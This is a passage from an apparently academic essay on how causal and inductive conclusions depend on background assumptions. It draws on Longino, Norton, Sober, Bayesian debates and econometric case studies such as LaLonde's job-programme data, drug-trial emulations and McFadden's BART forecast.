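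In her 1990 book *Science as Social Knowledge*, Longino called her position contextual empiricism. Experience is still the basis of knowledge, but it supports a hypothesis only together with background beliefs. The philosopher K. Brad Wray explains that her main opponents were positivists such as Hempel, who thought that theory-independent observations could confirm or refute a theory. The book discusses chipped stones left by early humans. Researchers who thought that men's hunting drove human evolution took the stones for hunters' tools, while those who gave women's gathering the central role thought people had used them to dig up and prepare plants.

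### Bismuth and wax

The philosopher John Norton goes further and denies that there are any universal rules of induction, the kind of inference whose conclusion goes beyond its premises. In a 2003 article he compared two inferences. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. They have the same form, but only the first is a good inference, because samples of an element generally share their physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. Norton calls his view the material theory of induction because he holds that facts about the subject matter license an inference.

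In *What Powers Inductive Inference?*, Norton (2021) asks how the series 1, 3, 5, 7 continues. The next number is 9 if these are the odd numbers, 11 if they are 1 followed by the odd primes, and 2 if they are the decimal digits of 359/2,645. The four numbers alone don't favour any of these continuations.

Galileo faced this problem when he studied falling bodies. If a body falls one unit of distance in the first interval of time, it falls three in the next equal interval, then five, then seven. But he also knew that these ratios stay the same whatever unit of time he used. If we double the unit, we have to add the distances in pairs. The odd numbers give 1 + 3 = 4, 5 + 7 = 12 and 9 + 11 = 20, which are again in the ratios 1 to 3 to 5. The primes give 4, 12 and 11 + 13 = 24, which are in the ratios 1 to 3 to 6, so they fail. Norton proves that the only possible laws make the distance fallen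 in the t-th unit of time proportional to

t^p − (t − 1)^p,

where p is some positive number. The distance in the second unit is then 2^p − 1 times the distance in the first. Galileo's figure for this ratio was 3, so p must be 2, and the rest of the series follows. Given this one fact about falling, a single measured ratio is enough to settle what no list of numbers could settle alone.

Norton gives a similar account of randomised trials. The researcher may calculate how often chance would produce her result if the treatment did nothing, but only because the patients were in fact assigned at random. Fisher's method therefore depends on a fact about the particular trial, even though it looks like a general rule.

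### When the simplest hypothesis is wrong

Scientists often prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued since the 1980s that this preference, known as parsimony, is justified only given assumptions about the subject. His main example is the family trees of species. Biologists have often chosen the tree that needs the fewest evolutionary changes to explain which species share which traits. In 1978 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein showed that this method can lead to the wrong tree.

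Suppose the true evolutionary tree has species A and B on one side and C and D on the other, with one branch leading to each species and a fifth joining the two sides. Each trait comes in two forms. If A and B share one form, and C and D the other, the true tree needs one change and the other trees need two. If A and C share one form, and B and D the other, a false tree needs the fewest changes.

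| Chance that a trait changes | Traits favouring the true tree | Traits favouring the false tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on every branch | 8.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.4 on the branches to A and C, 0.1 on the others | 6.8% | 12.4% |

When all branches evolve at the same rate, the simplest tree, the one that requires the fewest changes, is usually the true one. When A and C evolve faster than the others, they often arrive at the same form by coincidence, and a biologist who picks the simplest tree will wrongly group them together. Studying more traits will make her more confident in the wrong tree. Whether parsimony is a good guide therefore depends on how these species evolved.

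Norton takes the same view of explanation in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, another chapter of his book. He examined well-known cases in which scientists seem to have accepted a theory because it explained the evidence best. He expected to find some feature of good explanations that makes them likely to be true, but found that the support came from the failings of the rival theories, which either contradicted the evidence or needed extra assumptions that nothing supported. Schurz and Gebharter defend the core axioms of causal diagrams as the best explanation of patterns of dependence. If Norton is right, their defence also depends on the failings of the alternatives.

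### Aspirin and water

Some philosophers have applied the argument to causal evidence. Suppose the clinic randomly chooses half of a group of patients with headaches and gives them aspirin dissolved in a large glass of water. The others get nothing. Headaches ease in 70 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second. This is good evidence that aspirin relieves headaches if the patients were not dehydrated. But if dehydration caused their headaches, the water alone could have produced the difference, and we can learn nothing about aspirin from the same records.

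The truth about aspirin is the same in both situations, but these records support the claim in only one of them. The context also includes the people asking the question, who need to agree on what counts as relief. They may reasonably demand stronger evidence when a mistake would be dangerous, or accept weaker evidence in an emergency.

If the clinic gives the second group a glass of plain water, it doesn't need to know whether its patients are dehydrated. It still has to assume that the two drinks differ only in the aspirin, and that the patients can't taste the difference and react to it. These are also assumptions about this particular case, but they are much safer than one about dehydration.

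### The argument in steps

These examples suggest a general argument.

1. A causal conclusion goes beyond the data.
2. For any conclusion that goes beyond the data, there are possible circumstances in which the data would be the same and the conclusion would be false.
3. So anyone who draws the conclusion has to assume that the actual circumstances are not like that.
4. The principles that hold in every case do not rule out all such circumstances.
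5. So every causal conclusion depends on at least one premise particular to its field or situation.

Step 1 has only trivial exceptions. For example, an average effect on recovery must lie between −1 and 1, whatever the records contain. Manski's range of −0.4 to 0.6 is more informative, but it assumes that the clinic's patients do not affect one another. Even Fisher's modest conclusion, that the draw made a difference to somebody, assumes that nobody rigged the draw.

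The causal hierarchy theorem proves a version of step 2 for observational records, since two models can match on everything observed and still imply different effects of treating everybody. Cartwright put the same point as "no causes in, no causes out". For an experiment, the awkward circumstances include a dishonest lottery or a letter with side effects.

Step 4 is the most open to dispute. Norton supports it by arguing that every attempt to find one fact that would support all inductions has failed. The best-known attempt is John Stuart Mill's principle that nature is uniform. But nature is not uniform in most respects, and Mill could not say in advance in which respects it is. The philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded that every version of the principle was either too strong to be true or too weak to be useful. Julian Reiss (2019), in *What Are the Drivers of Induction?*, replies that past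 failures do not prove that nobody will ever succeed.

The argument about causes does not depend on Norton's sweeping claim. It requires only that the known general principles be insufficient, and earlier examples show that they are. Consistency holds everywhere, or nearly everywhere, but in the example of two models with identical records, it allows the clinic's effect to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. The causal Markov condition is compatible with any data if the diagram joins every pair of variables. Faithfulness is more informative, but it is false when effects cancel.

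Norton argues that inductions would still depend on local facts even if we joined all those facts into a single statement that supported every induction. Anyone using the statement would have to find the part that applied to her problem and ignore the rest.

### Premises that are not facts

Reiss agrees with Norton that formal theories of induction fail, but he thinks facts are only one of several things that make an inference work. He adds theories, idealisations, purposes, and ethical, methodological and conceptual norms.

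An idealisation is an assumption that researchers know or suspect to be false but find useful. Reiss takes an example from the statistician David Freedman. Of 1,084 people on probation in one district, 34 per cent are black. Over six months the officers cite 119 people for breaking the rules, and 45 per cent of those are black. The gap is about 2.4 standard errors, which would be unlikely to arise by chance if citations were independent of one another. But an officer who has just cited somebody may be more inclined to cite the next person. When Freedman simulated such a process, the correct standard error was about 50 per cent larger than the usual formula gives. A correction of that size would shrink the gap to about 1.6 standard errors, which is not significant by the usual standard. Neither model describes the officers exactly, so somebody has to judge which is good enough for the purpose.

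Methodological norms matter because statisticians can agree on every fact and still disagree about the evidence. Suppose a researcher takes 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and their average is 0.2, two standard errors from zero. In classical statistics, this is significant at the 5 per cent level if she had always planned to stop at 100. If she had planned to take another 100 whenever the first batch was not significant, she gave herself two chances of a false positive. A standard correction then raises the threshold to about 2.18 standard errors, and her result is not significant. Bayesian statisticians usually regard her plans as irrelevant, and no further fact about the thing she measured would settle who is right.

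Ethical norms bear on inference because every inference risks error. A researcher who demands stronger evidence that a drug is safe will tend to accept fewer dangerous drugs but reject more safe ones. Norton answers that scientists usually report only how the evidence bears on a hypothesis, and that others decide what to do about it. Reiss accepts this for questions such as the spin of the electron, where nobody cares what the answer is, but thinks it is wrong about much of medicine and social science, where effects are small and people act on the results.

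Idealisations are also a problem for the probability argument, which holds that a conclusion is at least as probable as the premises that entail it. An assumption known to be false has a probability of zero, so it would set no useful minimum for the conclusion's probability. In practice a researcher relies on a different premise, that the assumption is close enough to the truth for her purpose. That premise is factual and can be highly probable, though in Freedman's example it would be false. Replacing the assumption with this premise lets Norton's theory cover idealisations, but this does not work for the dispute about when to stop measuring.

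### Putting the context in the prior

Bayesians can accept that context matters and still defend a universal rule, Bayes's theorem, for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The context goes into the probabilities they start with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* includes background information in the notation, so that the probability of the evidence depends on that information as well as on the hypothesis.

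Medical testing shows how well this can work. Reiss describes a test that detects 95 per cent of cases of a disease and wrongly gives a positive result to 1 per cent of healthy people. If 15 per cent of the patients have the disease, the probability that a patient with a positive result has it is

(0.95 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.01 × 0.85) ≈ 0.94.

If only one patient in a thousand has the disease, the same calculation gives about 0.09. The rule and the test result are the same in both cases, and the difference comes almost entirely from how common the disease is.

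Norton objects that the rule then contributes very little to the conclusion. Suppose somebody thinks the series 1, 3, 5, 7 is three times as likely to consist of the odd numbers as of 1 and the odd primes. Both hypotheses predict the four numbers with certainty, so Bayes's theorem leaves the ratio at three to one. The theorem does eliminate hypotheses that contradict the data, such as that the series begins 1, 2, 3, 4, but deduction alone would do that too.

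Bayesians often reply that people who start with different probabilities will come to agree as evidence accumulates. This is true when the hypotheses predict different data, but in causal inference the rival hypotheses often predict the same data. The clinic's original records, for example, fit both a treatment that raises recovery by 0.2 and one that has no effect but is given mostly to mild cases. Two researchers who disagree about which is true will therefore disagree by the same amount however many such records they collect.

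Reiss and Norton also doubt that we always have good reason to assign starting probabilities. Suppose explorers find one specimen of a new bird species, and it is black. Someone who sorts colours into black and not black might say that, before the find, the probability that all members of the species were black was a half. Someone who counts six basic colours might say it was a sixth. Without knowledge of related birds, neither choice is better.

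So the Bayesian reply does not refute the argument about context. Defenders of the universal rule and defenders of local facts agree that the data need supplementing with beliefs about the case. They disagree about whether those beliefs can always be expressed as probabilities and, if they can, whether a universal rule adds anything. For a clinic deciding what to believe about its treatment, this disagreement matters less than where its beliefs about the case come from.

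### What supports the background beliefs?

Suppose a researcher's conclusion depends on her belief that severity guides the doctors' choices. To defend this belief, she cites interviews in which the doctors say so. The interviews are evidence only if doctors report their reasons accurately. To support that belief she would need more evidence, which would depend on yet another belief. Longino recognizes that if every belief had to rest on evidence, the need for more evidence would never end.

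The philosopher Thomas Kelly objected in 2010 that Norton sometimes wrote as if facts licensed inductions and sometimes as if knowledge of the facts did. If the facts alone are enough, then a child who knows no chemistry reasons about bismuth as well as a chemist does, which is hard to accept. If a researcher has to know the facts, she must have learned them by an earlier induction, which required her to know something else already.

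Norton (2013), in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, answers that this regress depends on a false picture of science, in which support runs only from particular observations up to general facts, and each general fact needs a still more general one above it. He thinks that real bodies of knowledge have no such hierarchy. In his 2024 book, *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, he compares them to an arch, in which the stones hold one another up. One of his examples is radiocarbon dating, which researchers first checked against objects whose age they knew from historical records and now use to check and correct historical dates. Scientists may also adopt a premise provisionally and look for support for it later. In a summary of the book, Norton (2025) maintains that this account needs no universal rule to complete it.

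He adds that universal rules are harder to justify. If someone justifies the rule "expect past patterns to continue" by pointing out that it has worked so far, she has used the rule to support itself. If she appeals to another rule, she must then justify that one.

Norton's account of how scientists proceed is convincing, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts all the scientists' beliefs at once, because beliefs can support one another and all be false. This doubt doesn't favor the minimal-assumptions ideal either, because the belief that a lottery was honest faces the same regress as the belief that severity guides the doctors. In an actual dispute, a researcher only needs premises that she and her critics have better reason to believe than the conclusion she wants to draw from them.

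### Can people with different beliefs settle anything?

Longino accepts that the relation between evidence and hypothesis is "thoroughly" relative to background beliefs, in the sense that no amount of evidence can finally settle whether a background belief is correct. This may seem to let everyone reach whatever conclusion suits them, but she denies that it makes science irrational. On her account, a person is rational if she assesses evidence consistently with her own background beliefs. To be objective, she must also state those beliefs so that others can criticise them.

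Her 1990 book treats objectivity as a property of communities and gives four conditions that make a community more objective. The community has recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its members share some standards that critics can appeal to, and they change their beliefs in response to criticism. Qualified members have equal intellectual authority, so nobody can ignore an objection because of who made it.

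Some disputes about instruments went much as Longino recommends. Angrist stated openly that the draft lottery might affect earnings through college, and Kuziemko's evidence of dodging down then showed that the error could also run the other way. Both relied on background beliefs, but they shared enough of them for the argument to progress.

Criticism removes only the assumptions that somebody doubts. If everyone in a field shares a false belief, its members may satisfy all four conditions and still be wrong. Longino's demand for equal authority partly remedies this, since people with different backgrounds are more likely to notice an assumption that others share, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Two groups with almost no beliefs in common might also never reach agreement, though people who study the same clinic rarely differ that much.

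### Some premises or many premises

The argument from context supports the claim that a useful causal conclusion always depends on some contextual premise. If that is right, researchers cannot reach the most ambitious version of the minimal-assumptions ideal, in which a conclusion rests on axioms alone. Relying on fewer or weaker contextual premises could still be better than relying on more or stronger ones, though some critics of the ideal seem to infer otherwise.

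The five steps establish that at least one premise is needed, but they have no bearing on how many a researcher should accept. In the aspirin trial, the clinic that gave the second group plain water still made assumptions about its patients, but it no longer had to assume that none of them were dehydrated. Every row of Manski's table for the clinic depends on there being no interference, but the row that adds exchangeability is riskier than the row that adds only a weaker claim about the patients' prospects.

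A contextualist would need a different argument to show that fewer or weaker premises are no better. They could argue, for example, that in a particular case a strong premise has better support than the weak one offered in its place. That can happen, but only when the strong premise does not entail the weak one.

Cartwright, a leading defender of local knowledge, also uses a form of the probability argument. In *Big Systems Versus Stocky Tangles* (2017), she distrusts long arguments from very general principles because each step is a little doubtful, so the chance that at least one is false becomes large. She recommends many short arguments instead, each tied to concrete facts, with premises from different sources.

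A calculation shows why this can work. Suppose one argument has five independent premises, each with a 0.95 probability of being true. The probability that all five are true is about 0.77. Now suppose a researcher has three short, independent arguments for the same conclusion, each with a 0.7 probability that all its premises are true. The probability that at least one of them has only true premises is 1 − 0.3³, or about 0.97.

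The researcher with three arguments needs only one of her three sets of premises to be true, and that is a weaker assumption than any one of the sets by itself. If we simply counted premises, we would miss this and might rank her conclusion as the less secure, because she may have used more in total.

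## When does adding background knowledge improve a causal conclusion?

Economists have argued since the 1940s about how much theory a causal conclusion should draw on. They have also done more than most to test their methods against known answers, and drug researchers have recently run such tests on a larger scale.

### Measurement without theory

In 1946 Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell published a large study of booms and slumps. They carefully measured the ups and downs of many economic series and put off explaining them. In his 1947 review, *Measurement Without Theory*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans compared the book to the work of the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who found regularities in the planets' orbits that Newton explained only later. Koopmans respected the precedent but thought economists needed to measure and explain at the same time.

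Koopmans mainly objected that Burns and Mitchell could not choose what to measure without some idea of what causes a slump. In part of their book they used seven series, including pig iron production and railroad stock prices, and defended the choice in a few lines. Koopmans replied that a series is worth studying only if it matters to how slumps arise or whom they hurt. Wide swings in interest rates, for instance, may be unimportant if employment stays steady.

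Koopmans also argued that nobody could use measurements like Burns and Mitchell's to predict the effects of a policy. Burns and Mitchell found that manufacturers' stocks of finished goods tend to grow in slumps and shrink in booms. Manufacturers might be misjudging demand, or they might be building up stocks on purpose while labour is cheap. Better forecasts of demand would shrink the stocks in the first case and do little in the second, but the series look the same in both. Koopmans used "theory" to mean an account of how groups such as dealers and workers behave, from which an economist can work out the combined result.

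### How large is the bias?

By the early 1980s, economists had plenty of theory but little trust in one another's results. *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (Leamer, 1983) describes a farmer who notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost and concludes that bird droppings help the crops. Another farmer concludes from the same data that shade helps them. Leamer thought economists were like these farmers but presented themselves as running controlled experiments.

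He split an estimate's uncertainty into two parts. One comes from chance and shrinks as the sample grows. The other comes from bias, and the researcher has to judge its size beforehand because the data contain no information about it. At the clinic, the estimate from 100 patients had a standard error of 0.1. Suppose the researcher thinks the bias is as likely to be positive as negative and is typically about 0.1 too. The two variances add, so her total uncertainty is √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.14. With 10,000 patients it is √(0.0001 + 0.01), which is still about 0.10.

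Leamer thought that even randomised experiments could be biased. He imagined a technician who uses a calculator to assign fertiliser at random to plots of land. In the sun the calculator overheats and produces large numbers, which the technician takes to mean "no fertiliser", so only the shaded plots get fertiliser. Anyone who admits that something like this fanciful story could happen has to allow for some bias. Leamer therefore thought that experiments differ from other studies only in degree, although the bias in many experiments is small enough to ignore.

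Economists also made matters worse by fitting many models, perhaps thousands, and reporting the one they liked. Imbens (2022), in *Causality in Econometrics*, recalls that Leamer used American murder rates to show that the death penalty could appear either to deter murder or to encourage it, depending on the choice of regression. Leamer wanted economists to show routinely how their results change with their assumptions.

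In *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (2010), Angrist and Pischke judge that this advice had a good but not revolutionary effect. They credit the improvement in economics to research design, meaning the use of real experiments or natural ones such as the draft lottery. A researcher who knows how people came to be treated can assume less about what else affects their earnings.

### The structural reply

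Other economists start with a structural model, which describes how people make decisions and what constrains them. They estimate its parameters, such as how much people will pay to save an hour, and use them to predict what people would do in new circumstances. Imbens describes this tradition as starting from choice and the other as starting from chance. In a fish market, for example, nobody sets prices at random. A day with many keen buyers has high prices and high sales, so comparing expensive days with cheap ones does not show how buyers respond to price. An economist needs a model of supply and demand to see what is wrong with the comparison and what might fix it.

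Structural economists deny that the design-based approach assumes less. Michael Keane argued in 2010 that all work in econometrics relies heavily on prior assumptions, and that structural work differs mainly in stating them. In 1997, James Heckman had considered what would happen if employers in 1970 spent less on training young men whose draft numbers made them likely to be called up. The lottery would then have lowered some men's later earnings even if they never served. So whether the exclusion restriction holds for the draft lottery depends on how employers behave, which is a question of economic theory even if the lottery is a natural experiment.

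Keane is right that the design-based economist assumes something about behaviour, but she assumes less than a structural modeller does. She can estimate the effect of being eligible for the draft without assuming anything about employers, and needs an assumption about them only to estimate the effect of service. A structural model of the same men would need that assumption too, along with an account of how they chose between college, work and the army.

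Extra assumptions make it possible to estimate effects that no experiment has tested. Suppose a clinic randomly charges some patients £10 for a treatment and others £20, and 50 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second accept. The trial shows the effect of raising the fee from £10 to £20 without any theory of how patients decide. But if the clinic is considering a fee of £30 or £15, which the trial did not test, it needs assumptions about how patients decide in order to predict how many will accept.

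| Assumed response to the fee | Uptake at £15 | Uptake at £30 |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra £10 loses 20 patients in 100 | 40% | 10% |
| Each doubling of the fee loses two patients in five | 37% | 22% |

Both rules fit the trial's results exactly. They predict nearly the same uptake at £15, which lies between the fees the clinic tried, but very different uptake at £30. Leamer makes the same point about fertiliser, where infinitely many curves fit the results of an experiment at two doses. The design-based economist gives up the question about £30 or runs another trial. The structural economist answers it now, but her answer is only as good as her reasons for choosing one rule over the other. Heckman also advocated a compromise, credited to the economist Jacob Marschak, in which a researcher estimates only the features of a model that the decision depends on, since many decisions require much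 less than the whole model. Another option is to use Manski's bounds, which here would give a range for uptake at £30.

### Taking a result somewhere else

Anyone who uses a trial's result outside the trial needs premises of this kind, even if the treatment stays the same. Suppose a trial finds that a treatment raises the recovery rate by 0.3 among young patients and by 0.1 among old ones. Eighty per cent of the trial's patients are young, so the average effect is

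0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26.

In a town where only 30 per cent of patients are young, the same effects give

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.16.

The second figure is correct if age is the only difference between the two populations that matters for the effect. The trial's lottery doesn't support that premise, because it made the treated and untreated patients similar to each other but didn't make either group similar to the town's residents.

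Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out, in a series of papers from 2011 onwards, when a result transfers and how to recalculate it. They draw one causal diagram for both populations and mark each variable whose causes may work differently in the two places. Leaving a variable unmarked is an assumption that nothing about it differs except through the other variables in the diagram. Recalculating by some set of characteristics Z is correct if, among people with the same Z and the same assigned treatment, it makes no further difference to the outcome which population they come from. With a star for the new population, the formula is

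P\*(Y | do(A = a)) = sum over z of P(Y | do(A = a), z) × P\*(z).

The first factor comes from the trial and the second from a survey of the town. With age as Z, this is the calculation that gave 0.16.

The diagram matters because the same arithmetic can produce an error. Suppose the trial recorded whether patients book appointments on their phones, but not their age. Three quarters of the young patients book by phone and none of the old ones do. The phone users are then all young, with an effect of 0.3, while the others are half young and half old, with an effect of 0.2. A second town has the same ages as the trial, but only 20 per cent of its patients book by phone because the service is new. Recalculating by phone use gives 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.22. The correct answer is still 0.26, because a new booking service does not change how anybody responds to the treatment. Phone use is a weaker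 sign of youth in the second town than in the trial, so the clinic should have used the trial's figure unaltered.

The calculation is different when the populations differ in something that happens after treatment. If the treatment works only in patients who absorb it, and raises their recovery rate by 0.4, the average effect in a trial where 65 per cent absorb it will be 0.26. To predict the effect in a town, the clinic needs to know what share of people there would absorb the drug if they took it, which no survey of untreated people can show directly.

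Pearl and Bareinboim proved that their rules are complete, so if the rules yield no formula, the diagram and the available data do not determine the answer. But the diagram has to come from knowledge of the two places, and a researcher who fails to mark a real difference between them will get a wrong number with no sign of the error.

Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Formalising causal inference as prediction on a target population*, think that the standard framework encourages people to neglect whether results hold elsewhere. According to a count they cite of articles in the *American Political Science Review* from 2015 to 2019, only 11 per cent of the experimental studies included a formal analysis of this question. In their version, the researcher predicts the average outcome of a particular future group under each treatment, without using potential outcomes for the people already studied.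 This requires two assumptions about the group. The average prediction for the group must be close to the average prediction for the people studied, and the predictions must be right on average for the group.

Suppose that 70 per cent of the young and 40 per cent of the old recovered with the treatment. The average predicted recovery rate is then 64 per cent for the trial's patients but 49 per cent for the town, which has few young people. The clinic can calculate this 15-point gap from the patients' ages before it treats anybody. If it then treats everyone in the town and 45 per cent recover, the predictions for the town were 4 points too high on average. So if the clinic had expected the trial's 64 per cent, 15 points of its 19-point mistake came from the mix of patients and 4 came from the predictions.

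This is an advantage over assumptions about an abstract probability distribution, which nobody can compare with anything. However, the second check comes only after the decision and covers only the treatment that people received. If a town treats everybody, it never finds out whether the prediction for untreated patients was right. To check the effect, the town has to leave some people untreated, preferably chosen by lot.

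### Replacing the control group

A direct way to test whether a method's assumptions do any harm is to use it where a randomised trial has already given the answer. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986. An American programme had given up to a year of supported work to people with very poor job prospects, chosen by lot from a pool of applicants. The trial showed a gain of $886 in 1978 earnings for the men, who included former addicts and former prisoners, and a gain of $851 for the women.

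LaLonde then replaced the real control group with people from national surveys, as an economist without a trial would have had to do. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews the results. The men in the programme had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. Regressions that adjusted for differences such as age and schooling often gave large negative estimates of the programme's effect on earnings, and the estimates varied widely with the choice of regression. How well a regression fitted the data was little help in choosing the right one.

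LaLonde also tried a method with stronger assumptions. It uses one equation for who joins the programme and another for earnings, and allows unrecorded traits to affect both. To get an answer, the researcher must either name something that affects joining but not earnings or assume a particular bell-shaped distribution for the unrecorded traits. The estimates came somewhat closer to the trial's but formed, in LaLonde's words, a "considerable range of imprecise estimates". No version of the model was better justified than the others on economic grounds, so the stronger assumptions did not solve the problem either.

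In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results with LaLonde's data, with estimates close to the trial's. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, for whom the trial's estimate was $1,794, and used only survey respondents who resembled the participants. Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with ten methods, several of which use machine learning. With one survey, every method gave a positive estimate, and several came near $1,794. With the other, the estimates ran from $4 to $2,420. When they dropped the people without a good match in the second survey, all the estimates turned negative, while the trial's estimate for the remaining participants was $306.

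They also used earnings in 1975, before the programme began, as a negative control, and every method estimated a large loss. So the surveyed men and the participants still differed in something important, and the estimates near $1,794 were probably right by luck. The estimates for particular kinds of men support this reading. They ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the trial, but from −$5,667 to $7,102 when using everybody in the survey that gave a good average.

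Better statistical methods therefore made the estimates agree with one another but not with the trial. The researchers still did not know why these men had ended up in the programme. The same paper gives a contrasting example, a survey of people who had played the Massachusetts lottery. The survey recorded six years of earnings before the win, and a search for false effects on past earnings found none. Those earnings probably capture most of the differences in players' prospects, so the extra information made it plausible to assume that the players were comparable.

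### Imitating drug trials

*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) offers a larger sample than one job programme. It reports on RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that imitated 32 drug trials using American insurance records. For each trial, the team wrote down who would count as a patient, which drugs to compare and which outcome to measure, and registered this plan before looking at the results. They then matched patients on more than 100 characteristics. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, patients on the drug had 0.87 times the rate of heart attacks, strokes and related deaths of the comparison group. The insurance records gave a ratio of 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after.

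Across all 32 trials, the correlation between the trial results and the results from insurance records was 0.82, where 1 would mean they lay on a straight line. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials the team could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16, where the results sometimes conflicted. In a trial of inhalers for lung disease, the new treatment reduced attacks, with a ratio of 0.85, but the insurance records gave a ratio of 1.13.

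The team divided the imitations into close and loose ones after seeing the results, which makes the division less convincing. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials and their non-randomized emulations*, studied 29 of the pairs and found that three features of the trials accounted for nearly all the disagreement beyond chance. Some trials began treatment in hospital, which insurance records do not show. Some made patients stop an existing medicine on entry, so the trial partly measured the effect of stopping. In others the drug took a long time to work, and ordinary patients often stopped taking it before then. But the analysts picked these three features from ten candidates using only 29 pairs, so the features may explain less of the disagreement than the fit suggests.

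A wider review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), gives some support. It collected 106 pairs of trials and imitations, including 29 from the earlier project. The correlation between their results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 close imitations. Across all the pairs, the imitations' results were 0.97 times the trials' on average, so they were not strongly biased in either direction. That average is more reassuring to somebody who will use hundreds of such studies than to a doctor choosing one drug. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, an analysis of 29 earlier reviews, also found close agreement on average, with a median ratio of 0.92. Yet 43.2 per cent of the differences were extreme, and in 17.6 per cent of comparisons the two kinds of study pointed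 in opposite directions and differed by a statistically significant amount.

Most of these researchers already knew the trial's result when they designed the imitation. The 2026 review mentions 16 older comparisons in which the observational study came out before the trial, and those studies overstated the mortality benefit, with a ratio of 1.31. The RCT-DUPLICATE team predicted ratios of 0.91 and 1.35 for two trials that had not yet reported, and the trials' results were 0.98 and 1.28. These are good forecasts, though the second trial was small and its result was compatible with ratios from 0.59 to 2.79.

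The project's trials were also easy cases, because the team chose ones for which insurance records contained the drugs, the outcomes and the main characteristics that guide doctors' choices. The results therefore show how well adjustment can work when researchers know a field thoroughly and have the right records, but not how well it works in a typical study.

### Forecasts from models of choice

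Structural models face their own test when they predict something that has not happened yet. In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden, who later won a Nobel prize, forecast how many commuters would use BART, a new railway around San Francisco. His team surveyed 771 commuters before it opened. The model gives each way of travelling a score V based mainly on its time and cost, and the share of people who choose option j is

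exp(V_j) / sum over all options k of exp(V_k).

McFadden used people's choices between cars and buses to estimate how much travel time and cost mattered to them. He then added a planned railway to the model as a new option, using its planned journey times and fares. The model predicted that 6.3 per cent of commuters would take the train, and 6.2 per cent did. The official forecast had been 15 per cent.

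The formula makes the very strong assumption that a new option takes customers from all existing ones in proportion. If half of the commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the city adds an identical blue bus, the formula predicts a third for each. In reality the drivers would keep driving and the bus passengers would split between the two buses. The forecast could be accurate despite this flaw because the train was not a near copy of any existing option. McFadden acknowledged that luck also helped. With 771 people, chance alone would typically move a share of 6 per cent by almost a percentage point, but it cannot account for the gap between 6 and 15. He was also careful about what he claimed. Imbens notes that McFadden, in his Nobel lecture, advised economists to avoid "the language of causality", although how people will respond to a new railway is plainly a causal question.

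Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin published a stricter test in 2006. Mexico had run a randomised trial of payments to poor families whose children stayed at school. Todd and Wolpin estimated a model of families' decisions without using any data on families receiving the payments, and its predictions tracked the trial's results. The model could predict the effect of the payments because the wages children could earn differed between villages. A family that keeps a child at school gives up the child's wage, so a school payment affects its choice in much the same way as a lower wage. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to find a scheme that they predicted would raise schooling by more at a similar cost. The trial could not have shown this, since it had tested only one schedule of payments.

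Other forecasts have failed. Competition authorities use structural models to predict how much prices will rise when two firms merge. In 2006 Craig Peters compared such predictions with the actual fare changes after five US airline mergers in the 1980s, and the predictions were often far off. Much of the error arose because the airlines' costs or the way they competed had changed in ways the model ruled out.

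People remember striking successes and failures, so these cases cannot show how often structural forecasts are right, but they help explain what separates a useful assumption from a harmful one. Todd and Wolpin assumed that families treat a peso of lost wages like a peso of payment, and they had reasons for this belief and a trial to check it against. LaLonde's second method assumed that traits nobody had recorded followed a bell-shaped distribution, and economists had no reason to expect that shape apart from its convenience. Both assumptions are strong, and counting assumptions would not distinguish them.

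### Evidence that fails in different ways

For some important questions, researchers have neither a good experiment nor a trusted model. In the early 1960s, unemployment was above 5 per cent in the United States and about 2 per cent in western Europe, and economists credited European governments' intervention in the labour market. By the mid-1980s, European unemployment had passed 10 per cent, and economists blamed the same intervention. Claveau (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Economics*, uses this history to show how hard the subject is. Governments don't assign labour laws at random, and a theory that economists could reverse so easily gives little guidance.

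For such questions, Claveau's *Evidential Variety as a Source of Credibility for Causal Inference* proposes estimating the same effect by several methods with different weaknesses. Leamer had worked out that if two studies have unrelated biases of the same typical size, averaging them halves the variance due to bias. At the clinic, this would reduce a typical bias of 0.1 to 0.1 ÷ √2, or about 0.07, which adding patients could not do. But if the two biases have a correlation of 0.8, the typical bias falls only to 0.095. Leamer compares repeating one kind of study to asking more and more people to measure a coin's width with a ruler instead of fetching a micrometer.

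A second study can strengthen a causal conclusion when its chance of bias is independent of the first's. Suppose a researcher thinks a treatment is equally likely to work or not. Each study has a 0.6 chance of being sound. A sound study gives the right answer, and a biased one always reports that the treatment works. One favourable study raises her probability that it works to 1 / (1 + 0.4), or 0.71. A second study that is biased exactly when the first is will always agree with it, so it leaves her probability at 0.71. A second favourable study with an independent chance of bias raises it to 1 / (1 + 0.4 × 0.4), or 0.86.

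The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann argued that two matching answers from one source can sometimes support a conclusion more than matching answers from two sources. If unreliable sources answer at random, a source that gives the same answer twice is more likely to be reliable. Claveau replied that unreliable studies are usually biased rather than random, so most of the argument for varied sources still holds. He also found that when sources are partly dependent, making them more independent does not always strengthen their support.

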